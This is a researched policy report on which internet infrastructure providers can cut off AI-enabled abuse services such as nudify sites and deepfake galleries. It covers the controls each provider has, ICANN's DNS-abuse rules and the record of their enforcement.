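# Internet infrastructure providers and AI-enabled abuse services: who can cut them off, on what grounds, and with what safeguards

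## What AI-enabled abuse services are and what keeps them online

An AI-enabled abuse service is a website or other online service used mainly to make, sell or distribute abusive material or attacks produced with AI. The best-studied kind is the nudify service, which turns an uploaded photo of a real person, nearly always a woman, into a fake nude or sexual image or video. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, made or shared without that person's consent.

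The operators of these sites depend on companies known as infrastructure providers. They rent a domain name from one company and a server from another, and many use a third to shield the server from attack. Most of these providers are ordinary businesses with many lawful customers. They do not help design the abuse, but some of them could make a site unreachable within hours.

### The kinds of service

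Making a convincing fake nude used to take skill or money. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that commissioned videos cost $87.50 on average on MrDeepFakes, a video site and forum that has since closed, while nudify sites charge about $0.64. The gap is more than a hundredfold, though nudify customers usually buy a still image rather than a video.

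*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), the same group's full study, examined 20 such sites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to depict the person in a sexual act. Half stated that the user needs the subject's consent, but none verified it. Five sold their best customers access to an API, a connection through which another program can send in photos and receive the results, and some operators let the buyer add a brand and set prices. A new nudify site may therefore be little more than a storefront for a service that somebody else runs, and that service would keep running if the site were taken down.

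Where the category ends is less clear. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted 181 websites that turn photos of real people into sexual images. The count includes face-swap tools, image editors and clothes changers, some of which were built for other purposes but lack safeguards. It excludes AI companions, where ISD sees the main risk as impersonation and deceptive interaction, and AI pornography generators, because many of them invent their characters and do not need photos of real people. One of the ten sites tested by the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) also offered a watermark remover and a background remover. On that site, the word "nude" produced an error, but "lingerie" and "bikini" worked. A provider that wants to act against nudify services has to decide whether that site is one. *It Takes a Forum*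 (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) notes that some nudify services run as bots inside the messaging app Telegram. A bot needs no domain name, so these services fall outside the chain of providers described below.

Publishing sites store and show finished images. The most notorious was MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users according to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. American authorities have recently acted against such sites by seizing their domain names. The Justice Department seized several in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026), and in September the Manhattan district attorney seized twelve more, which held AI-generated videos of over 1,200 people. Those twelve sites also let users make new material, as Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes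 down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, so one site can both generate and publish. Much NCII never reaches a dedicated site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that users delivered finished images through general file-hosting services, which many people use for ordinary purposes.

Sites with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are a separate category because consent is irrelevant to them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that companies can compare files with databases of known illegal images of children, but nothing in a picture of an adult shows whether she consented to it. The databases help less with AI output, since a newly generated image is in none of them. CSAM sites overlap considerably with nudify services. Offlimits found that most of the sites it tried would undress minors, and NCMEC, the American clearinghouse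 for reports of child exploitation, received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate CSAM (cited in Medeiros and colleagues).

Two further kinds of service have little to do with sexual images. Some sellers offer access to AI models without the usual restrictions. They either resell a commercial model using stolen account keys, leaving the keys' owners with the bill, or run a freely downloadable model that has been modified not to refuse requests. The seller's site may show only a price list. Phishing sites built with AI, by contrast, show visitors ordinary phishing, which providers already have routines for handling. AI wrote the fake bank page and perhaps the message that lures people to it.

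### Why generating and publishing are different problems for a provider

Abusive material on a publishing site has a URL, so the woman in a video can send the link to a provider, and somebody there can open it. According to *Content Delivery Networks (CDNs) Overview and Illicit Material Considerations* (Hardaker, 2022), a useful report states what the material is, the addresses of both the page and the file, where the viewer was, and the exact time.

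An abuse report about a nudify site usually cannot point the provider to a file, so the provider has to judge the tool itself. The fake nude does not exist until a customer uploads a photo, and at first only the customer sees it. If the victim finds out, it is probably because the picture turned up in a school chat group, and she cannot tell which site made it unless it carries the site's watermark.

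Seventeen of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues displayed women in some state of undress on their front pages, which is some evidence of what the sites offer. Proving that a tool works as advertised is harder because it requires using the tool. The researchers decided on ethical grounds not to upload anyone's photo, even a stock photo. Offlimits instead ran its tests on images of people generated with ChatGPT, including girls of about 14 and 6. A hosting company's abuse desk that repeated the tests on the images of girls could produce illegal images.

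Operators argue that their terms of use make the customer responsible, and that a customer could upload a picture of himself. Offlimits answers that the operator is the producer, because its software generates the image and its servers store it. Offlimits seems to have the better argument. The operators' defence is weaker still because none of the 20 sites checked for consent and some advertised the undressing of "girls".

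The remedies also differ. A provider can ask a publishing site to delete one video and settle the rest of the dispute later. With a nudify site, it has few options besides demanding a different product or dropping the customer. Ding and Suresh argue that measures aimed only at distribution leave victims to chase an endless supply of new images, which is a reason to act against generators first. But closing a generator does not remove the images customers have already saved, while closing a publishing site at least temporarily removes the place where strangers find them.

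### One visit, from the typed name to the delivered page

Suppose someone opens a nudify site at fakery.example. (Internet standards reserve the ending .example for illustrations, so nobody can own this name. Read it as if it ended in .com.)

The operator of a site gives contact details and a payment to a registrar, a company that sells domain names, and becomes the registrant, the holder of the name. The registrar passes the order to the registry, which keeps the master list of all names with a given ending. The American company Verisign is the registry for .com. The registry's entry lists the names of the servers that can supply the site's numerical network address. A DNS (domain name system) operator runs those servers, which translate domain names into such addresses. Hardaker writes that the DNS operator is usually also the registrar, since registrars sell the two services together.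 ISD found that privacy services hid the registrant's identity in the public record for 80 percent of the domains it examined.

When a visitor types the name, the browser sends it to a resolver, a lookup server run by the visitor's internet provider or a public service such as Google's. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server, at the top of the system, which directs it to the registry's servers. Those direct it to the DNS operator's servers, which return an address.

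In the simplest arrangement, that address belongs to the host, the company whose machines store the site's files and run its programs. But fakery.example uses a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers around the world that stand between visitors and the host, keep copies of pages near visitors, and absorb attacks. The address therefore leads to the CDN. There, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document confirming that the machine may answer for fakery.example, and the two set up an encrypted connection. A certificate issuer granted the certificate after an automatic test showed that the applicant controlled the domain name. The test usually doesn't check the applicant's identity or the site's content. The CDN then delivers the front page, fetching any parts it hasn't stored from the host.

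The visitor uploads a photo of a classmate. It passes through the CDN to the host, where the operator's program puts it in a queue. On one site that Offlimits tested, 125 jobs were ahead in the free queue. The program then sends the photo to an image model, which may run on the same machine, on rented processors in another country, or behind another nudify company's API. The finished picture comes back by the same route.

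Visitors to the site connect to the CDN rather than to the host, so a complainant who looks up the site's address finds the CDN's name, not the host's. The CDN knows where the host is because it fetches the site's pages from there.

| Provider | What it can know about the site | Contract with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The name, the contact details the registrant gave (true or false), the means of payment | Registration agreement |
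| Registry | The name, its registrar and its name servers; for many endings the registrant's details as well | Usually none; it deals with the registrar |
| DNS operator | The addresses behind the name and the volume of lookups | Service terms, often the registrar's |
| Resolver | That somebody looked up the name | None; it serves the visitor |
| Certificate issuer | That the applicant controlled the name | Subscriber agreement, often through the CDN or host |
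| CDN | The host's address, the account details, the traffic and any stored copies | Terms of service, sometimes for a free account |
| Host | The customer's account and, at least in principle, the files and programs on the machine | Hosting agreement, sometimes through a reseller |

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian group most of these companies with the firms that supply sign-in buttons, calling them all "critical service providers". That is reasonable for an overview of the whole trade, but it obscures the difference between a host, which can look at the photos on a site, and a registry, which has only the site's entry in a list of domain names.

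One company may also appear in several rows. Cloudflare, for example, is a CDN, a registrar and a DNS operator, and it also runs a public resolver. Complaints to different parts of such a company concern different services with different terms.

More than half of the nudify sites in ISD's sample sit behind one mainstream CDN. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that well-known companies are among the suppliers of nudify sites, and *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports the same of sites that host the images. ISD says it has no evidence that the companies are aware of this. In 2022, Hardaker had expected people who distribute illicit material to mostly avoid CDNs and instead choose "bulletproof" hosts, which offer to ignore complaints. But an operator can use both by putting a mainstream CDN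 in front of a bulletproof host.

### How far ICANN's contracts reach

People who want a website taken down often turn to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN cannot shut down individual websites, but it has contracts with the registries of generic endings such as .com and .org and with the registrars that sell names under them. The registrars' contract requires them to include certain terms in their own agreements with registrants, so ICANN's rules reach the operator of fakery.example indirectly. Those rules include a duty to act on "DNS abuse", a closed list of mostly technical harms that includes phishing but not fake nudes. ICANN's bylaws also bar it from regulating website content.

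Hosts and CDNs have no such contract because they have never needed anything that ICANN could withhold. A registry needs an entry at the root of the naming system, and a registrar needs accreditation to sell generic names. A host needs only machines, a connection and a block of network addresses, which it gets from regional bodies with their own rules. ICANN can therefore hold Cloudflare to its obligations for a generic name that Cloudflare registered, but it has no authority over Cloudflare's CDN service for a site whose owner registered the name elsewhere.

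ICANN's abuse duties for generic registries do not bind the registries that run country endings, mostly for historical reasons. Engineers assigned .uk in 1985, thirteen years before ICANN existed. Nominet, a British company, now runs it under its own policies and British law, and signs its own contracts with the registrars that sell .uk names. Some national registries have exchanged letters or short agreements with ICANN, but these do not include those duties. The same is true of country endings that do not look like one, such as .ai, which is popular with AI companies but belongs to the Caribbean territory of Anguilla.

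Each company therefore decides much of this for itself, and outsiders may see very little of how it does so. MrDeepFakes went offline for good in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A year later, Ding and colleagues still listed that provider as unknown. The notice gave no details of who, if anyone, had complained, or whether the operator had a chance to reply. A company could cut off a lawful site just as quietly.

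## What each provider can switch off, and what else goes down with it

Several companies could have been the "critical service provider" that ended MrDeepFakes, and they differ greatly in how precisely they can act. Anyone can look up the registrar in the public record, but it has some of the least precise controls. The host has the most precise ones, but a CDN usually hides its identity.

### Registrars and registries

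A registrar or registry controls a domain name by setting status codes, which are labels on the name's entry in the registry's database. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains the standard set. (EPP, the Extensible Provisioning Protocol, is the format registrars use to send orders to registries.) Registrars set the codes that begin with "client", and registries set those that begin with "server". If they conflict, the registry's code prevails.

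A registrar can take a site offline by setting the status code clientHold on its domain name. The registry then drops the name from its zone file, the published list of which name servers answer for each name. A resolver looking up fakery.example gets the reply that the name does not exist. A registry can do the same by setting serverHold, which the registrar cannot lift. Under either hold, the operator remains the registrant, and the provider that set the code can bring the site back by removing it.

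A lock stops the registrant from moving the name to another registrar, changing its details or deleting it, but leaves the site running. Many honest owners ask for locks to protect against theft. Against abuse, a lock is useful mainly alongside a hold, because it stops the operator from taking the name to a more tolerant registrar and having it switched on again. Providers most often use the two together, according to *DNS Technical Abuse* (2020), a guide from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which brings together governments, companies and civil society.

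A registrar or registry can also replace the name servers listed for a domain name, which sends visitors to a different machine. That machine may show a police notice or record who is still trying to connect. The registrar or registry can instead transfer the name itself to a new holder. Providers generally take either step only when a court or the police formally request it.

Deletion is a poor control, although it sounds like the most drastic one. The gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group's *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021), a guide by the registries of generic endings, calls it irreversible, and also ineffective because the offender can register the same name again. Neither drawback applies immediately. ICANN gives a deleted name a 30-day redemption period, in which the registrar can restore it for a fee, and the registry releases the name five days after that. Deletion therefore works much like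 a hold for 35 days, after which anyone can register the name, including the operator who lost it.

All these controls act on the whole domain name because the registry's entry contains nothing smaller. When a visitor opens fakery.example/gallery/17, the browser uses only fakery.example to look up the site. It later sends the rest of the address to the CDN or host over the encrypted connection. The registry has no entry for page 17 to delete and holds no copy of the page.

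Subdomains, such as shop.fakery.example, go down with the name as well. ICANN's *Advisory*, which explains its abuse rules to registrars, gives the example of a car-dealer franchise with a phishing page on one franchisee's subdomain. A hold would cut off every other dealer and the company's email, so the registrar in the example writes to the franchise and sets a deadline for removing the page. As ICANN says, a company acting as a registrar can act only on the whole name, but many registrars also run the DNS service for the names they sell. A DNS operator can remove the records for one subdomain and leave the others working, though it cannot remove a single page. A hold can also take down unrelated sites if their name servers have hostnames ending in fakery.example.

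A domain hold leaves the site's files in place. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *DNS Level Action to Address Abuses* (2021) stresses that visitors can still reach the site through its IP address. This works if the site has its own server, but is much less useful for a site behind a CDN, where thousands of sites may share one address and the CDN needs the domain name to select the right one.

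### How quickly a hold works

Setting a hold takes moments, but resolvers keep using answers they have already stored. Each DNS record has a time-to-live, which is how long a resolver may keep it. *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (2024) gives this period as the worst-case delay before a change reaches every resolver. The period is usually short for the records that hold a site's address. *Enhanced Performance and Privacy via Resolver-Less DNS* (2019) found that, among 10,000 popular sites, 40.2 percent of the ordinary address records had a time-to-live of exactly five minutes and only 12.5 percent had one of more than half an hour.

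A hold is slower than those figures make it look. It removes the registry's pointer to the site's DNS operator, which publishes the address records. A resolver that has stored the pointer can keep asking the operator for those records until the pointer expires too, which may take a day or two. Some visitors therefore lose the site within minutes, while others can still open it the next day.

The registry for .us, GoDaddy Registry, accidentally demonstrated these effects when it blocked zoom.us, the domain of the video-call company Zoom, on 16 April 2025. *zoom.us Outage* (Bezsonoff, 2025), the registry's own account, reports that the block lasted from 2:25 to 4:12 p.m. Eastern time and followed a misunderstanding with Zoom's registrar. The trade site Domain Incite thought the block sounded like a serverHold. *Zoom Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025) reports that Zoom's own name servers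 were still answering, but the registry's pointer to them was missing. Most users were back about 20 minutes after the registry lifted the block, a lag that Zoom (2025) attributed to stored records. The registry has since added a lock to zoom.us to prevent such blocks.

Providers usually take longer to decide than to make the technical change, and measurements of the decision time differ widely. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) timed the suspension of phishing domains after they appeared on public blocklists. The average was about an hour, and reporting the domain to the registrar as well made little difference. But the sample included only domains that went down within a month, so the average leaves out cases that registrars ignored. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found an average of 11.5 days between a phishing domain's detection and its deregistration.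 That figure may instead be too high, because a domain on hold is still registered and the count could include days after the site went offline. Both studies cover phishing, which registrars know how to recognise. A nudify site will probably take longer, because somebody has to judge what the tool does.

### Content delivery networks

The visitor's encrypted connection ends at the CDN, so the CDN sees the full address of each page and can act on one page alone. It can show a warning before the page or instead of it, and remove the warning just as easily. The page stays on the host, and some warnings let the visitor click through to it.

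A CDN can also delete its stored copies of a file and refuse to store new ones. Every request for the file then passes through to the host, which slows a site full of large videos and raises its traffic bill. This would barely affect a nudify service, because each finished picture is new and goes to one customer.

If a CDN ends service altogether, the whole site is affected, and possibly every site in the customer's account. The site may go offline at once, but the operator still controls the domain name and can point it at another CDN or directly at the host. Hardaker expects publishers of illicit material to replace a lost CDN immediately, and notes that even lawful businesses use several CDNs to limit the harm if one fails. An operator who goes without a CDN loses its protection against attacks and exposes the host's address. *Bad Gateway*, Squire's study of extremist websites, reports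 that when the forum 8chan lost both Cloudflare's protection and its registrar in August 2019, another company supplied both services in less than a day but dropped the forum two days later.

The CDN's mildest option is to pass a complaint to the host, or to tell the complainant who the host is. This takes nothing offline, but it may be the most useful step because it leads to a company that can delete the material. It achieves little with a bulletproof host, and it can endanger the victim if the host forwards her complaint, with her name on it, to the operator. Information held by a CDN can also help the police. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of websites that sell attacks meant to knock other sites offline, mentions an operator whose arrest in 2018 began with an investigation into his Cloudflare service.

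### Hosts

Only the host can remove the material at its source, and how precisely it can do so depends on the type of hosting it sold. With managed hosting, where the company looks after the software, its staff can delete one file and leave the rest of the site alone. With an unmanaged server, the customer holds the passwords, so the host has to demand that the customer delete the file. If the customer refuses, the host can disconnect the machine or close the account. Closing an account takes down everything the customer keeps there, which may include several sites. Disconnecting a shared machine would also cut off the other customers who use it.

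When a host deletes a site, the files disappear from its server at once, but a CDN may keep delivering its stored copy until the copy expires or somebody clears it. A host can reverse a suspension in minutes, but it can restore a deleted site only if somebody kept a backup. If nobody did, the site may be lost for good. An operator with a backup can also set up the site on a new server under the same domain name, and visitors may notice only a short outage.

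To cut off a nudify service, a host has to stop a program, and which host does so matters a great deal. Where the site is only a storefront for another operator's API, closing its server removes that one site, while closing the API's server would disable every site that buys from it. Vu and colleagues could see a similar arrangement among attack-selling sites, because other people's programs kept sending attack orders to domain names that the police had already seized. Ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of those automated sessions. If the supply of nudify models is similarly concentrated, the APIs' hosts are much better targets than the storefronts' hosts.

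### Certificate issuers

A certificate issuer can revoke a site's certificate by publishing a notice that browsers should no longer trust it. A browser that sees the notice warns the visitor or refuses to connect. But browsers check for revocation unevenly, and some load the page anyway when the check gets no answer. The site's operator can also get a new certificate from another issuer, often free and within minutes, and many CDNs arrange this automatically. Revocation is therefore close to useless for taking down content, though it makes sense when someone has stolen a site's secret key.

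### What it costs to come back

A new domain name costs very little. Nearly half of the phishing names that Nosyk and colleagues examined were on sale for $2 or less. Traffic is harder to replace, because customers have saved the old address and other sites link to it. In December 2022, American authorities seized the domain names of 48 services that sold attacks. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours and most under names that closely resembled the old ones, but Vu and colleagues found that the new names drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic.

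Losing a domain name does damage partly because the operator can no longer forward visitors to a new one. An operator who loses only a host or a CDN keeps the name and, with it, his customers. In 2015 a registrar cancelled 8chan's name but let the owner redirect it to a new one, and the site regained its popularity ranking in less than a month. After the 2019 cancellation, which allowed no redirect, the ranking fell by half or more, according to Squire. The comparison is rough, because in 2019 the forum was also offline for long periods, but it suggests that a provider that ends service should decide what happens to the old name.

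| Control | What it takes down | Delay once the provider acts | Reversible? | What stays reachable | Operator's cost of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nothing | None | Yes | Everything | None, but the name cannot move |
| Hold | Everything under the name, including email | Minutes to a day or two | Yes | The files, sometimes by numerical address | A new name and a lost audience |
| Changed name servers or transfer | The same | The same | Yes, if the new controller agrees | The same | The same |
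| Deletion | The same | The same | For 30 days | The same | A new name, or perhaps the old one after 35 days |
| CDN warning page | One page or a whole site | Minutes | Yes | The page on the host, sometimes after a click | Low |
| CDN refusal to cache | Stored copies only | Minutes | Yes | The whole site, more slowly | Higher traffic bills |
| End of CDN service | One site or one account | Minutes | Yes | The host's server | A new CDN, or exposure to attack |
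| Complaint passed to the host | Nothing by itself | Until the host acts | No, once the address is out | Everything | None until the host acts |
| Removal of a file by the host | One file | None, except for stored copies | From a backup | The rest of the site | Another upload |
| Suspension of an account or server | Everything the customer keeps there | None, except for stored copies | Yes, until erasure | The name, and services kept elsewhere | A new host and a backup |
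| Certificate revocation | Secure connections to the names on the certificate | Varies by browser | No, but easy to replace | Often the whole site | A new certificate, often free |

### A mixed site and a single-purpose site

An invented photo-sharing site, snapshare.example, has 10,000 pages, three of which show unlawful fake nudes. Another invented site, fakery.example, has 40 pages, all of which support a nudify tool: the upload form, price list, sample pictures and help pages.

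The host of snapshare.example can delete the three unlawful pages and leave the site's 9,997 lawful pages up, but if the registrar puts the domain name on hold, all the lawful pages go down too and the staff lose their email.

The result is reversed for fakery.example. A hold takes down 40 pages, and nobody loses anything of independent use. The more precise measure fails, because the tool keeps running after the host deletes three sample pictures. The usual advice on whom to contact first fails too. For complaints about content, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network recommends starting with the site operator and the registrant, then going to the host, and only after that to the registrar and the registry. The first message may well settle a complaint about snapshare.example, but the operator and registrant of fakery.example are the offender, so the first useful contact is the host.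 If the host is bulletproof, a hold may be the only remaining control with much effect.

A hold always removes 100 percent of a site's lawful material, if it has any, so that percentage cannot separate the two cases. A better measure is how much of what goes down is lawful: 99.97 percent on snapshare.example and practically nothing on fakery.example. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network uses much the same test, the proportion of a site given over to the abuse, as one of its conditions for acting on a name, together with the registrant's bad faith and the lack of any alternative. (Whether a measure is proportionate involves more than this arithmetic.)

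The result also depends on whether one counts pages or use. Offlimits tested a site that offered a background remover next to its undressing tool. Suppose such a site has one page for each tool and receives 1,000 photos a day, 900 for undressing and 100 for background removal. Half of its pages are lawful, but only 10 percent of its use is. The share of use describes the site far better. The operator has that figure, and the host or CDN might be able to estimate it from the traffic, but a registrar can see only the two pages and has to guess.

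## What counts as DNS abuse, and where AI-generated abuse falls

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and the registries of generic domain endings to act against "DNS abuse" once they have enough evidence of it. Whether they have to act on a complaint therefore depends first on whether the harm is on ICANN's list of DNS abuse. A registrar that receives a complaint about a nudify site may look at the site, guess how people use it and leave it alone, but it has much less freedom with a phishing page.

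### The list and the duty to act

ICANN's list of DNS abuse has five entries, with definitions taken from its own security advisers. Malware is software that runs on a device without the user's consent and disrupts it, gathers sensitive information or breaks into private systems. A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information such as a password, often through a copy of a familiar website. In pharming, the attacker usually tampers with DNS lookups so that people who type the right domain name arrive at a fraudulent site. Spam counts only when it delivers one of the other four, so spam that only advertises a nudify site is not DNS abuse.

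The registrar's duty begins when it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough readily available information to reasonably determine that someone is using the name for DNS abuse. For phishing, a good report includes the full address of the page and a screenshot that shows which bank or agency the page imitates. Even if a report has little detail, the registrar still has to investigate and should consider what it can easily check itself, such as the customer's account and the reported page.

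It must then act "promptly", which the contracts do not define in hours or days. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the negotiators discussed stricter rules but feared they would lead to rash suspensions of hacked sites and slow responses in urgent cases. If ICANN asks, the registrar has to explain why its speed was reasonable. ICANN's advisory on the new rules gives the example of a five-day-old domain name, held by a new customer, that shows only a fake bank login. The registrar confirms this and puts the name on hold within two business days, though ICANN adds that this is not a deadline.

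Appropriate mitigation is whatever is reasonably necessary to "stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse, given its cause, its severity and the collateral damage. "Disrupt" allows milder steps, such as the letter and deadline in ICANN's car-dealer example, when a criminal has hacked an honest business's site.

A registry has a lighter duty, since it only has to contribute to stopping the abuse. It must at least send the name and the evidence to the registrar or act itself. ICANN expects registries to refer most single names to registrars and to act directly against large threats, such as a botnet whose software keeps generating new names across many registrars. In the advisory's example, the registry redirects those names within six hours of confirming the abuse and, at the request of the police, creates names that nobody has registered yet. Registries must also periodically check all names under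 their domain ending for DNS abuse, which registrars don't have to do for the names they sell.

### Why website content stayed out

The registrars and registries proposed the new duty themselves in November 2022, and ICANN accepted their conditions. One condition was that the amendments would not cover "website content abuses".

The voting rules gave the companies a lot of power over the amendments. The registrars' amendment needed the votes of registrars with 90 percent of all registered names, after an adjustment that evened out their voting weight. Abstentions counted as no votes, so registrars with little more than a tenth of the adjusted total could have blocked it. The amendments passed with 94 percent approval among registrars and 80 percent among registries, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2024), a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments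 advise ICANN. A version with a list of content harms would probably have failed.

ICANN also had a legal reason to agree. Its bylaws say it "shall not regulate" services that use the internet's names and addresses, or the content those services carry. ICANN adopted this limit in 2016, when the United States government gave up its oversight of the naming system and many people worried that someone would use control over names to police speech. The bylaws still allow ICANN to make and enforce contracts that serve its mission, which is to keep the naming system stable and secure.

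Technical abuse is not entirely separate from content, since a registrar recognises a phishing page by looking at it, as ICANN advises registrars to do. The five harms all work mainly against people who are using the internet, by infecting their devices, diverting their lookups or stealing their passwords. A nudify site, by contrast, gives its users what they want and harms women who may never have heard of it. It makes little sense to treat a stolen password as a worse harm than a fake nude, but ICANN's list is easier to defend as a description of its job, because people cannot rely on the naming system if they cannot trust a domain name to lead to the right place.

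Older clauses in the contracts do cover illegal content, but weakly. Registrars must investigate reports of any kind of abuse and respond appropriately, and they must have someone with authority to act review well-founded police reports of illegal activity within 24 hours. Many registries must also require registrars to prohibit customers from breaking the law, with suspension as a possible penalty. A registrar therefore has a contractual right to drop an unlawful nudify site and must deal with complaints about it, but it is not obliged to reach a particular result.

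### Wider definitions and the fears behind them

In 2019, eleven registries and registrars published a Framework to Address Abuse. It lists the same five technical harms and adds four kinds of content that a company should act on even without a court order: CSAM, the illegal online sale of opioids, human trafficking, and specific and credible incitement to violence. The signatories chose these four because they considered each a physical and often irreversible threat to human life. Sexual images of adults made without consent are not on the list. The Framework is voluntary, so ICANN cannot enforce it.

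The European Commission's *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) defines DNS abuse much more broadly, as any activity that uses domain names or the DNS protocol to do something harmful or illegal. That easily covers a nudify service. But the study separately addresses who should act, so the broad definition does not necessarily make the registrar the first company to do so. It says the host should act on a hacked site, and it reserves action on the domain name mainly for names registered in order to commit abuse.

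Governments have been less ambitious inside ICANN than the Commission's study might suggest. In 2023 the GAC supported the amendments as a first step and listed the definition among the points that needed more thought. Since then it has mostly pressed for better enforcement and new checks on registrants. The GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* briefing for March 2026 places trusted notifier programmes, in which companies prioritise reports from expert bodies, outside ICANN's remit. Country registries are free to choose their own terms. Many European ones do not share ICANN's definition and prefer to assess each case, with a public authority where necessary, according to a post by their association, CENTR, summarised in Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*.

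Non-commercial users within ICANN campaigned for the narrow list. Writing in CircleID's *Looking Ahead*, Michaela Nakayama Shapiro of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that the narrow list protects lawful speech, because a hold on the *New York Times* domain over one disputed article would also take down the paper's recipes and election coverage. Shapiro also points out that countries disagree about which content is illegal. Under a broader list, registrars would face pressure to decide that for everybody.

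Business users fear that a narrow list leaves too much harm untouched. In CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse*, Mason Cole of the law firm Perkins Coie asks for a clear ban on CSAM and a definition that includes domain names imitating well-known brands. Cole complains that ICANN adopted none of the wider community's suggestions before the vote. Andrew Campling, a trustee of the anti-CSAM Internet Watch Foundation, also writes in *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* that the present measures may not deal with the wider misuse of domain names. Criminals may control a substantial share of new registrations under generic top-level domains, Campling writes, though the scale is disputed.

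Both camps expect governments to impose their own rules if ICANN does too little, but they disagree about how much is enough. In a comment on Cole's article, Volker Greimann explains that people bring so many problems to ICANN because it can bind companies all over the world, and "there is no ICANN for hosters", nor for CDNs. But Greimann thinks action on domain names will never remove the sources of abuse, and would like similar bodies for the other providers.

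The case for keeping the list narrow is weakest for CSAM, which is illegal almost everywhere and which hardly anybody defends as speech. Opponents of adding it can still object that including one type of content would make it easier to add others. Nudify services are a harder problem for those who want a wide list, because the law on these tools differs between countries while ICANN's contracts apply in all of them. ICANN's compliance staff would have to decide which country's law a registrar should apply when the operator is in another country.

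### Five cases

Under ICANN's contracts, a registrar first asks whether somebody is using a domain name for one of the five listed harms. It considers the evidence and what action to take only if the answer is yes. Some cases that fall outside the five harms still count as abuse under the wider definitions.

| Case | ICANN's contracts | 2019 Framework | European Commission study |
|---|---|---|---|
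| AI-written phishing page | DNS abuse | DNS abuse | DNS abuse |
| Nudify service | Outside the list | Outside the list, if it depicts only adults | DNS abuse |
| Gallery of AI-generated NCII | Outside the list | Outside the list, if it depicts only adults | DNS abuse |
| AI-generated CSAM | Outside the list | Content on which companies should act | DNS abuse |
| Nudify site that installs malware | DNS abuse, because of the malware | DNS abuse, because of the malware | DNS abuse on both counts |

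An AI-written page that asks visitors for their bank passwords under false pretences is phishing, just as it would be if a person had written it. Shapiro argues that AI increases the scale of such attacks without creating a new category of abuse, and this seems right. If the domain name is new and has no other use, the registrar should put it on hold.

Suppose fakery.example is a nudify service that sends its customers the pictures they paid for. It involves no malware, botnet or diverted DNS lookup. It isn't phishing either, because nobody tricks the customer into handing over his photo and card number. (A site that only pretended to undress people in order to collect card numbers would be phishing, and the registrar would have to act.) The 2024 duty therefore doesn't apply, but the older one still requires the registrar to investigate the complaint and respond appropriately. If the registrar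 investigates and decides to leave the site up, ICANN will have little ground to object.

**A gallery of AI-generated non-consensual intimate images (NCII)** is not DNS abuse under ICANN's definition, because ICANN's list has no entry for this kind of content. A link to the images is better evidence than a complaint about a nudify tool, but it does not change the classification.

**AI-generated CSAM** is also outside ICANN's list, but registrars that signed the Framework have promised to act on CSAM without waiting for a court order. The Framework predates current image models, and it is not entirely clear whether it covers wholly synthetic images. A company would probably decide that by looking at the law that applies to it. The Framework's CSAM entry may also cover many nudify services, since Offlimits found that most of those it tried would undress minors.

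If a nudify site also installs malware, the registrar must act, but only to stop the malware. If the operator planted it, the obvious measure is a hold on the domain, which also takes down the undressing tool. If a criminal hacked the site and put the malware there, the registrar may instead tell the operator to remove it. Once the operator has done so, the registrar's duty ends and the nudify service can continue, so the contracts protect the site's visitors but not the women in the photos.

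### What enforcement has achieved

In the first two months, ICANN received 1,558 complaints about DNS abuse and other abuse and opened 40 investigations under the new rules, 38 of them into registrars. As a result of the investigations, registrars suspended 2,528 domain names and disabled 328 phishing websites (ICANN, 2024). The websites were on subdomains of hacked domain names, and the registrars could remove them individually because they also hosted the sites.

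After six months, the total was 192 investigations, with over 2,700 names suspended and more than 350 websites disabled, according to ICANN's *New Report* (2024). Only about 200 of those names had been suspended in the last four months, so the high early figure probably came from a few cases with many names each. The pace later picked up. By April 2026, ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), which uses ICANN's figures. These investigations had contributed to action against over 25,000 names, or about 50 per resolved case.

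ICANN investigates very few of the abuse complaints it receives. From July 2025 to June 2026, it closed an average of 1,168 a month and rejected 97 percent of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). A surge in complaints in the spring raised that share, but it is still about 95 percent without May, when ICANN closed 6,045. Some of the complaints rejected as invalid were true. Of the 5,034 phishing complaints that ICANN rejected in May, 2,853 concerned names already suspended or disabled, and 2,110 others lacked evidence that anyone had first reported the name to the registrar or registry (ICANN, 2026).

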